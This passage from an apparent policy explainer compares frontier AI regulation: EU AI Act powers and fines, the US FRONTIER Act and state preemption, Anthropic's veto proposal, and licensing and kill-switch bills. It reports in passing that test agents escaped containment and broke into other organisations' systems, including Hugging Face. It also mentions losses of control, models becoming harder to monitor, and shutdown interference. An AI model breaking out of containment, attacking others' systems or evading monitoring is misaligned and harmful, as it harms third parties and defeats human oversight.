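|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

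An attack on another company's computers can therefore require a report even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's emergency-services office decided that the Hugging Face attack fell below its threshold. As in California, the deadlines start only when the company learns that its model was involved.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral signed the Code. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter in July 2025. It said other parts of the Code would harm innovation and the copyright rules went too far. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond what the Act required. Meta must still comply with the Act, but the AI Office has to judge its compliance without the Code's common format.

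### Powers and fines

The Commission's mildest power is to request documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the company must give them access. An implementing regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers the technical means of access and how experts are chosen, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

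The Commission can then require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company can avoid such an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding if it accepts them. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this to EU competition law, under which companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour.

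The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Refusing a request for information can itself lead to a fine, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, points out. For a provider with a turnover of €40 billion, the calculation is:

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

That is about 11 days of the company's revenue. California can fine it $1 million for one violation, an amount the company would earn in less than 15 minutes.

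The difference matters when complying is expensive. Suppose proper testing would delay a release by a month and cost this company €200 million in lost sales. A company that cared only about money would run the tests if it thought skipping them carried more than a one-in-six chance of the maximum fine (€200 million ÷ €1.2 billion). A single $1 million penalty would not persuade it to test, even if it were certain to be caught.

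In practice, the Commission may fine a company much less than the maximum. In July 2026 it fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That competition law allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover, but this fine was well under 1% of the annual revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company. An order to withdraw a model from the European market could cost a company more than a fine, and would take effect while the model was still commercially important.

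### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Each letter was titled "Simple request for information", but Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the letters as legally binding.

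Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Virkkunen said about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions about safety, and about 20 received questions about copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*). The copyright letters went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor joined informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq.

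The safety questions covered security (including whether companies test models in environments the models cannot break out of), the use of outside evaluators, and monitoring after release. The Commission also sent the companies guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation. On 11 September its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

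OpenAI and Anthropic drew the most attention. Agents from both companies had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and both had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about this. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this an investigation. It was probably not yet a formal one, since Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the first step is always a request for information and that the office could also open investigations.

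The Commission had already gone back to both companies on 6 November to ask how many incidents had occurred, which of them took place in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed afterwards, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Companies that cannot follow what their agents are doing would struggle to answer the other questions too.

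The Commission has had mixed results with incident reporting so far. Officials said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their incidents before the public knew, The Financial Express reported. That is a better result than California's. But Virkkunen said in November that the Commission still lacked complete information, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A large fine may persuade a company to report the incidents it knows about, but it will help with unnoticed ones only if it also leads the company to monitor its agents better.

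By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a restriction or an evaluation of its own under these powers. Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow up the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

### Models that stay inside the company

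The Act's rules for general-purpose models apply when a provider places a model "on the market", which normally means supplying it to others as part of a business. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether and how far the Act covers internal deployment.

The Act's preamble offers one argument that the Act covers internal use. According to the preamble, the rules should not apply to a provider's own model used for purely internal processes, but only if those processes are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose internal model writes most of the code for its commercial products might not qualify for this exemption. Pistillo also notes that the Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. This suggests that its drafters were thinking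 about internal use, although a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's reach.

However, a developer could claim either of two exemptions for a model that helps to build its successor. One covers models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The word "solely" weakens the first claim, because commercial developers usually do this research to sell the result. The second claim is harder to rebut, because the successor is still in development.

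The incidents of 2026 made this a practical problem because they happened during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This reading could be challenged in court. An agent that breaks into a company's servers has affected the market, but nobody has supplied it to a customer. The testing exemption does exclude tests "in real world conditions", which might help the Commission, but the Act defines these as tests that a company plans outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave the test environment.

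The official's reading would also make the Act apply only after containment had failed, when a duty to assess and reduce the risk in advance could do little good.

The Commission may have a simpler case against OpenAI. One of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack was Sol, the company's flagship, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. If OpenAI was selling Sol in Europe at the time, it had to reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, whatever the law says about unreleased models. The Commission has declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU. This argument would not apply to an incident involving only models that the company had never released.

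### Staff and expertise

Even where the Act clearly applies, someone has to read the documents and judge whether they are right. The Next Web reported that the AI Office's unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people when the Commission's powers took effect. Pisonero Hernández puts the number working on AI safety at 40, out of 140 in the whole office. About 10 companies received safety questions, and the Code covers four main risks. If the unit treated each risk at each company as a separate assignment, it would have about 40 assignments, more than one for each of its 36 people. Each assignment could involve several models, and every new release brings another report.

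In May 2026 five members of the European Parliament from different political groups told the Commission in a letter that the office's resources did not appear to match the scale and complexity of its work. The office needs expertise as well as money. Virkkunen has said that the models are now so advanced that evaluating them takes exceptional expertise and enough time. People with that expertise can usually earn far more at the companies they would be supervising.

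Before August, the AI Office and its outside evaluators also struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Companies must now grant access when the Commission formally demands it. But the office also needs somewhere secure to run the tests and people who can design them. The Commission says it is building its own secure test environments, etailment reported. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser and can consult the Scientific Panel's 60 experts. They serve part-time alongside other jobs, mostly in universities, so they can advise on difficult cases but cannot replace permanent staff.

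For now, the AI Office depends heavily on what companies tell it. The November open letter argued that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and that the EU should build the capacity to check them, for example on compute use and test results. An omission in a model report is hard to find without repeating some of the tests. If companies expect nobody to repeat them, they may put the chance of a fine below one in six, the level at which testing paid in the earlier example, even though the maximum fine is €1.2 billion.

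### The burden on European developers

European companies have objected to the Act mainly because of cost and uncertainty. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone the Act's main obligations for two years. They argued that unclear and overlapping rules were making Europe less competitive. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies, associations and civil society groups, also found significant practical hurdles in applying the Act.

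The Commission refused to delay the rules for general-purpose models but agreed to delay others. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. These rules, which cover uses such as recruitment, affect many more European businesses than the rules for frontier models. The Commission argues that without a common law, each country might regulate AI differently and split the European market, while a lack of trust would slow the adoption of AI.

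The Commission has the stronger argument for systemic-risk models. Most of the companies that train them are American or Chinese, and they must follow the same rules as Mistral to sell in Europe. A small European firm that adapts someone else's model generally does not take on the original developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat it as a new provider only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original.

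A European start-up that wants to compete at the frontier carries a heavier burden, because it must write the same framework and arrange the same outside tests as OpenAI with far fewer people. The maximum fine is also proportionally higher for small firms, since €15 million is more than 3% of any turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. The Commission must keep fines proportionate and would be unlikely to go that far, but a start-up's investors may still take the risk into account.

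## The FRONTIER Act: a federal standard and the dispute over state laws

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require frontier developers to disclose much the same information as California law does, set larger fines, and require the biggest companies to use licensed outside assessors. It would also stop states from making most rules of their own on the same subjects, and this part has drawn the most opposition.

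### From the June draft to the July bill

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model motivated her to join him.

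Under the US Constitution, a valid federal statute overrides state laws that conflict with it, which lawyers call preemption. Congress can decide how far preemption goes. It can set a ceiling, which bars states from being stricter than the federal rule, or a floor, which lets them be stricter but not weaker.

The June draft would have frozen state regulation of how companies develop AI models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use AI. The freeze would have extended well beyond catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that it would have covered a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. In exchange, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress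 With Substantive Discussion Draft* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that these duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes. Meanwhile, the White House was working with Senator Marsha Blackburn on a rival package that combined preemption with protections for children and creators. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) concluded that the Obernolte–Trahan draft was unlikely to be the bill Congress used.

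The two sponsors then split the draft. Eleven bills containing most of it cleared the House Science Committee in July, and the safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan's office said in a press release on Capitol Releases that seven weeks of consultation had narrowed the preemption. The preemption does cover a narrower subject, but it no longer has an expiry date.

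### Who the bill covers

The House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties plus all those of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new frontier model; report safety incidents |
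| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

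The bill adopts part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal to identify companies by what they spend on AI. Its revenue test for a large developer works out to about $17 million a year, far below California's $500 million. But a company must meet both the spending and revenue tests to count as a large developer, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion and had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier.

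An official could raise these thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. So as training methods improve, only Congress could extend the law to companies that build equally capable models with less compute.

### Reports, frameworks and audits

The FRONTIER Act would require every frontier developer to publish a report, often called a model card, when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model. The report would cover topics such as the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. Unlike SB 53, the bill sets fines for small developers that don't meet this requirement.

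Large developers' safety frameworks would cover mostly the same topics as in California, including how the company decides whether to use a model internally. California lets each company set its own standards, but the FRONTIER Act would have the government set minimum requirements within 180 days. A large developer would also have to register before developing or operating a frontier model, and a privately held company would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Officials could not refuse a complete filing, so registration would not amount to government approval. A company that failed to register would pay $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, a negligible amount for any of the leading companies.

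The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, would check only whether a company had followed its own framework. For companies in the top tier, an independent verification organisation licensed by the government would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough, for models in internal use as well as those on sale. It would report at least every six months. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any weaknesses, and the organisation would give its opinion of that response a week later.

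The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose an assessor values a model's benefits at $20 billion a year and the cost of a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The break-even chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year:

0.02 × $1 trillion = $20 billion

A model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a trillion-dollar disaster would therefore pass, although many people would find that risk intolerable. No assessor could reliably tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance for an event that has never happened. The test also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, even if the people at risk gain nothing from it.

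### Incident reports and the responsible office

The bill counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this rule. On a plain reading, the rule would also have covered each of the more than 80 losses of control that OpenAI described to California's Attorney General, but the bill does not define "loss of control", and the company could dispute individual cases.

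A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe it had occurred. As in California and the EU, a company that failed to notice an incident would have nothing to report. But members of the public could also submit reports, so a victim such as Hugging Face could alert the government directly.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company that reported an incident 30 days late could therefore owe $30 million.

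A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would receive these reports, write the rules and license the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorises no budget for the office, and the registration fees would cover only the cost of the register. The June draft instead gave oversight to an existing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and authorised funding it at $100 million a year for three years, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

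A weak office could delay or even prevent the bill's most demanding requirement, that very large developers hire a verification organisation. The requirement would begin a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first organisation with room for clients, so it would never take effect if the office never issued a licence.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", but said it had flaws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the preemption and to the lack of any channel for whistleblowers. The June draft protected whistleblowers, but the July bill does not.

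### What section 9(b) would displace

Section 9(b) would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this section targets.

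States would keep the power to apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, regulate the people and businesses that use AI, protect minors from harm by AI systems, and decide how their own agencies buy and use AI. California could still have sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, because its case rests on general laws. States would lose much of their power to write rules, but their attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and could sue companies for breaking the federal rules.

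The word "new" could mean any obligation created after the federal law passes, in which case SB 53 would remain in force and only later additions would be preempted. The word "enforce" and the sponsors' summary suggest that Congress means to displace existing laws too, but a court might have to settle the question.

The ban protects anyone who builds an AI model, but the federal duties that replace state law apply only above 10²⁶ operations. A company that distilled a dangerous model using 2% of that amount would have no federal duties, and no state could require it to disclose the model's catastrophic risks.

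Finally, the bill doesn't delay the ban in section 9(b), but it would give large developers a year to publish their first federal framework. If the ban displaces existing state laws, a company could spend most of that year without any binding American framework. Congress could easily fix this by making the ban and the publication requirement start on the same day.

### Trahan's outline of November

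On 19 November, two weeks after the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. It would replace the ceiling with a floor, so that states could keep rules more protective than the federal ones. A floor would not give developers the "single, clear national standard" for which she had praised the bill in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

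The outline would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The July bill covers recursive self-improvement only indirectly, through reports on the risks of internal use. Under that bill, a developer could assess the danger of an internal model without disclosing how much of its research the model does. Trahan has not released the revised text, so it is still unclear what a company would have to measure or what an auditor would check.

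Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes to the joint bill and that Trahan might go ahead without him. No report has shown that he has since agreed, though some coverage describes the joint bill as being rewritten, which could suggest that both sponsors agree.

### Utah's HB 286 under a ceiling and a floor

Utah's HB 286 shows how much depends on this choice. The 2026 bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and for protecting children, and it would have protected whistleblowers. It died after the White House sent a letter opposing it. If Utah passed the same bill after Congress had enacted the FRONTIER Act, its parts would probably fare as follows:

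| Part of HB 286 | Ceiling in the July bill | Floor in Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety plan | Displaced, as disclosure about catastrophic risk | Survives if more protective than the federal framework rules |
| Child protection plan | Survives under the exception for minors | Survives, unless a stronger federal rule covers it |
| Whistleblower protection | Survives, as it is outside the three areas | Survives, unless a stronger federal rule covers it |

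The ceiling would remove the part that most resembles SB 53 and leave the rest. The floor's effect on that part is harder to predict because the federal minimum requirements do not exist yet. It would also depend on what "more protective" means, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. For example, a state might give companies 48 hours instead of 72 to report an incident, but count only incidents that injured someone. Its law would be stricter on time but weaker on scope, and a court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

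No federal statute barred Utah from regulating AI in 2026. The White House letter had no legal force, but it was part of a broader campaign against state AI laws. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge such laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sought comments on a statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal regulation and are therefore invalid.

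Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center, argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. He is right that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration can make one harder to keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker version in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and xAI. A federal minimum standard would help a state defend a stricter law in court, but legislators could still back down under pressure.

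### One rulebook or fifty

Supporters of a ceiling argue that companies should not have to follow a different AI law in every state. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption rather than lower spending, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

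The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general, of which CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025. It is weak evidence of the value of section 9(b), which targets a handful of laws that apply to a few large companies. Those laws share a template, and a company could meet the usual incident deadlines in all three states by reporting every incident within 72 hours.

The case for uniformity is stronger when applied to laws that states might pass in the future. If ten states each demanded their own auditor with access to unreleased models, the audits would cost more and the weights would be easier to steal. Developers also cannot practically train a separate model for each state, so the strictest state could set the rules for the whole country. OpenAI called for national rules in September, although it has also asked California to strengthen SB 53.

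States have replied mainly that Congress is too slow. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said state lawmakers had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled, according to MeriTalk. Under the June draft, a state that discovered a new danger one month after the law passed would have had to wait another 35 months to regulate how developers dealt with it. Three states enacted frontier AI laws in less than a third of that time, between September 2025 and July 2026. California proposed closing the gap in its definition of an incident only four months after the Hugging Face attack.

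Three years seems too long to freeze rules about a technology that changes this quickly, and the July bill's ceiling would last until Congress changed it. The best reply to this objection is that the bill already contains some of what the states want, including reports on any loss of control. A ceiling would be easier to defend if Congress regularly updated federal rules for frontier developers, but it has not yet passed any.

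The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that Congress should require much less and rely largely on existing law. California's lawsuit gives this view some support, since older laws allowed the state to act where SB 53 did not. But the state sued four months after the attack, and officials cannot use a lawsuit to learn, before something goes wrong, what a company's internal models can do.

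Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has worked with the Republican Todd Young on a framework that relies on voluntary best practices. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, argues that the framework would still preempt state laws by letting federal agencies occupy the whole field of AI regulation. That seems doubtful, because courts usually infer this kind of preemption from detailed federal regulation, and companies would not have to follow the framework's practices.

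### The votes in Congress

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next one, which Democrats will control.

Democrats could pass a bill in the new House without any Republican votes. They would need help for everything else, even if all their members voted in favour:

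| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These figures assume that every member votes. The 60-vote rule can stop even very popular bills. In September 2026 the House passed a bill on the electricity costs of data centers by 417 to 3. Senate Democrats then blocked it on a 57–43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). With 44 seats, Republicans will be able to block a Democratic AI bill in the same way.

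A federal ceiling would have trouble in the new House. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill with a floor. A floor would satisfy more Democrats but give Republicans and the industry less reason to support the bill, because companies would take on federal duties and still have to follow stricter state laws.

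Republicans have not always supported preemption, however. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The ban came with no federal safety rules in exchange, so the vote does not show how many Republicans would accept a federal floor that states could exceed. Four Republican senators might be enough to get such a bill through the Senate, but enacting it would require either Trump's signature or a veto override, which would take seven more Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House.

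## Approval before release: Anthropic's aviation-style proposal and the licensing debate

SB 53, the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act all let developers release a model without prior approval. Aircraft makers and drug companies, by contrast, need approval before they can sell their products. In June 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that frontier models should undergo technical testing, as aircraft do, and that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of any that threaten public safety.

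Amodei previously favoured transparency rules. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear what form the worst risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have missed the most important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its voluntary safety policy, where some requirements took a lot of work but turned out to matter little. He now thinks the risks are clear enough to regulate directly, largely because of Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's summary of its proposals, that model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

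### What Anthropic proposed

Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a framework for legislators. The framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with no products to sell, which would be exempt from SB 53's heavier duties.

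These companies would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report every six months. Each would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, examine the company's most capable models and publish a review.

A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

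- The company did not complete or publish the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic also lists several restraints on the agency that legislators could combine. They could forbid it to act on its own estimate of the danger, make it go to court for every remedy, and require it to treat equally capable models alike.

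### One model, from test to appeal

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual AI revenue trains a model called Heron with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half of California's threshold but five times the one Anthropic proposes. In January the company's tests show that Heron can guide a novice through several steps of making a dangerous virus. The company adds a filter to block such requests, concludes that the remaining risk is low and plans to start selling Heron in March. Its researchers begin using the model immediately.

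In February the evaluator tries to get past the filter and succeeds in one attempt out of 50. It publishes a review concluding that Heron poses a significant risk of catastrophe even with the filter. The company disagrees and keeps to its March date.

The evaluator's finding gives the agency grounds to act. If the law includes all of Anthropic's suggested restraints, the agency must ask a judge to stop the release. In an emergency it might be able to impose a temporary ban itself, which would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. The company can challenge the ban through a fast-track procedure. It might argue that the evaluator's best attack took more skill than a novice has, or that a rival is selling an equally capable model with a similar filter. Suppose the judge upholds the ban. The company rebuilds the filter, the evaluator fails to get past it in 3,000 attempts, and Heron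 goes on sale in June.

Anthropic is proposing a veto rather than an approval regime like aviation's. Heron would have gone on sale in March if the agency had done nothing, whereas an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it. The framework requires regular independent evaluations, but not one before every release. It is unclear whether the agency could stop a model's first release, because the fourth ground refers to models "as deployed" and the ban applies to "further covered models". Heron's internal use might count as deployment, but the law would have to specify this.

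A veto is useful only if someone examines the model in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for mandatory evaluations by the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center could not block a release under that proposal, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore have little force unless the center had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

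In October, Politico reported that Anthropic was circulating a draft bill in Congress with a much narrower veto. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so automated research would not qualify on its own. An evaluator that found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Heron would probably stay on sale, since a filter that fails once in 50 attempts does not show that an attack is imminent.

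According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Anthropic said the bill represented the proposals in its June framework. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Unlike Anthropic's draft, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, as Crowell & Moring note. Anthropic's draft would also override state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. In June the company had opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework. The draft does not seem to meet that condition, because it has fewer grounds for blocking a model.

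### Licensing proposals since 2023

The idea of licensing AI developers is older than any of the laws described so far. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities". The agency could withdraw the licence from a company that broke safety standards. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

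The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for a law in September 2023. An independent body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep the licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report harmful incidents.

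*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, suggested that governments begin with safety standards and registration. For stronger enforcement, a government could require a licence to deploy a frontier model and potentially another to train one. A training licence would apply before a dangerous model existed, but officials would have no model to test and would have to judge the company's plans and precautions instead.

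Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a narrower bill two years later, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. A developer could not release a model without complying, but the bill requires only participation, so a company could release a model that had performed alarmingly in the tests. The department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

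The National AI Charter Act, a 2026 framework by Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, would license both companies and models. Office of Congresswoman Pramila Jayapal's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026) compares the charter to those that national banks must hold. A new federal authority would grant charters to AI companies worth less than $1 billion, while Congress would have to approve charters for larger companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Companies would have to renew their charters every 10 years. Each high-risk system would have to pass tests in an isolated government facility and receive approval before release.

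The charter's conditions go far beyond safety. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and could not run search engines or social networks. Google could not get a charter in its present form, because it designs its own AI chips, runs data centers, trains models and operates the most popular search engine. Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear who would need a charter. Jayapal has not yet turned the framework into a bill. If she does, the largest developers will depend on a vote in Congress, which has not yet passed a frontier AI law.

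The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by contrast, would make companies keep the technical ability to shut down their models and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it after a serious incident, but it would not require permission for anything. Such incidents include a loss of control, interference with a shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, though this would not suspend the order, and could appeal to a federal court within 60 days. Disobeying the order could cost $20 million a day. A company with annual revenue of $40 billion takes in about $110 million a day, so it could ignore the order and lose less than a fifth of its revenue, at least until a court stepped in.

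The bill would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face attack that prompted it, because it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from the covered system in the previous calendar year. A model released this year earned nothing last year, so the bill would not cover a company's newest model unless the company's successive models count as one system. The Secretary could correct this when updating the definitions, which the bill requires within 90 days. Ted Lieu, the bill's sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, but it is still in committee.

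| Proposal | What needs permission | When the government acts |
|---|---|---|
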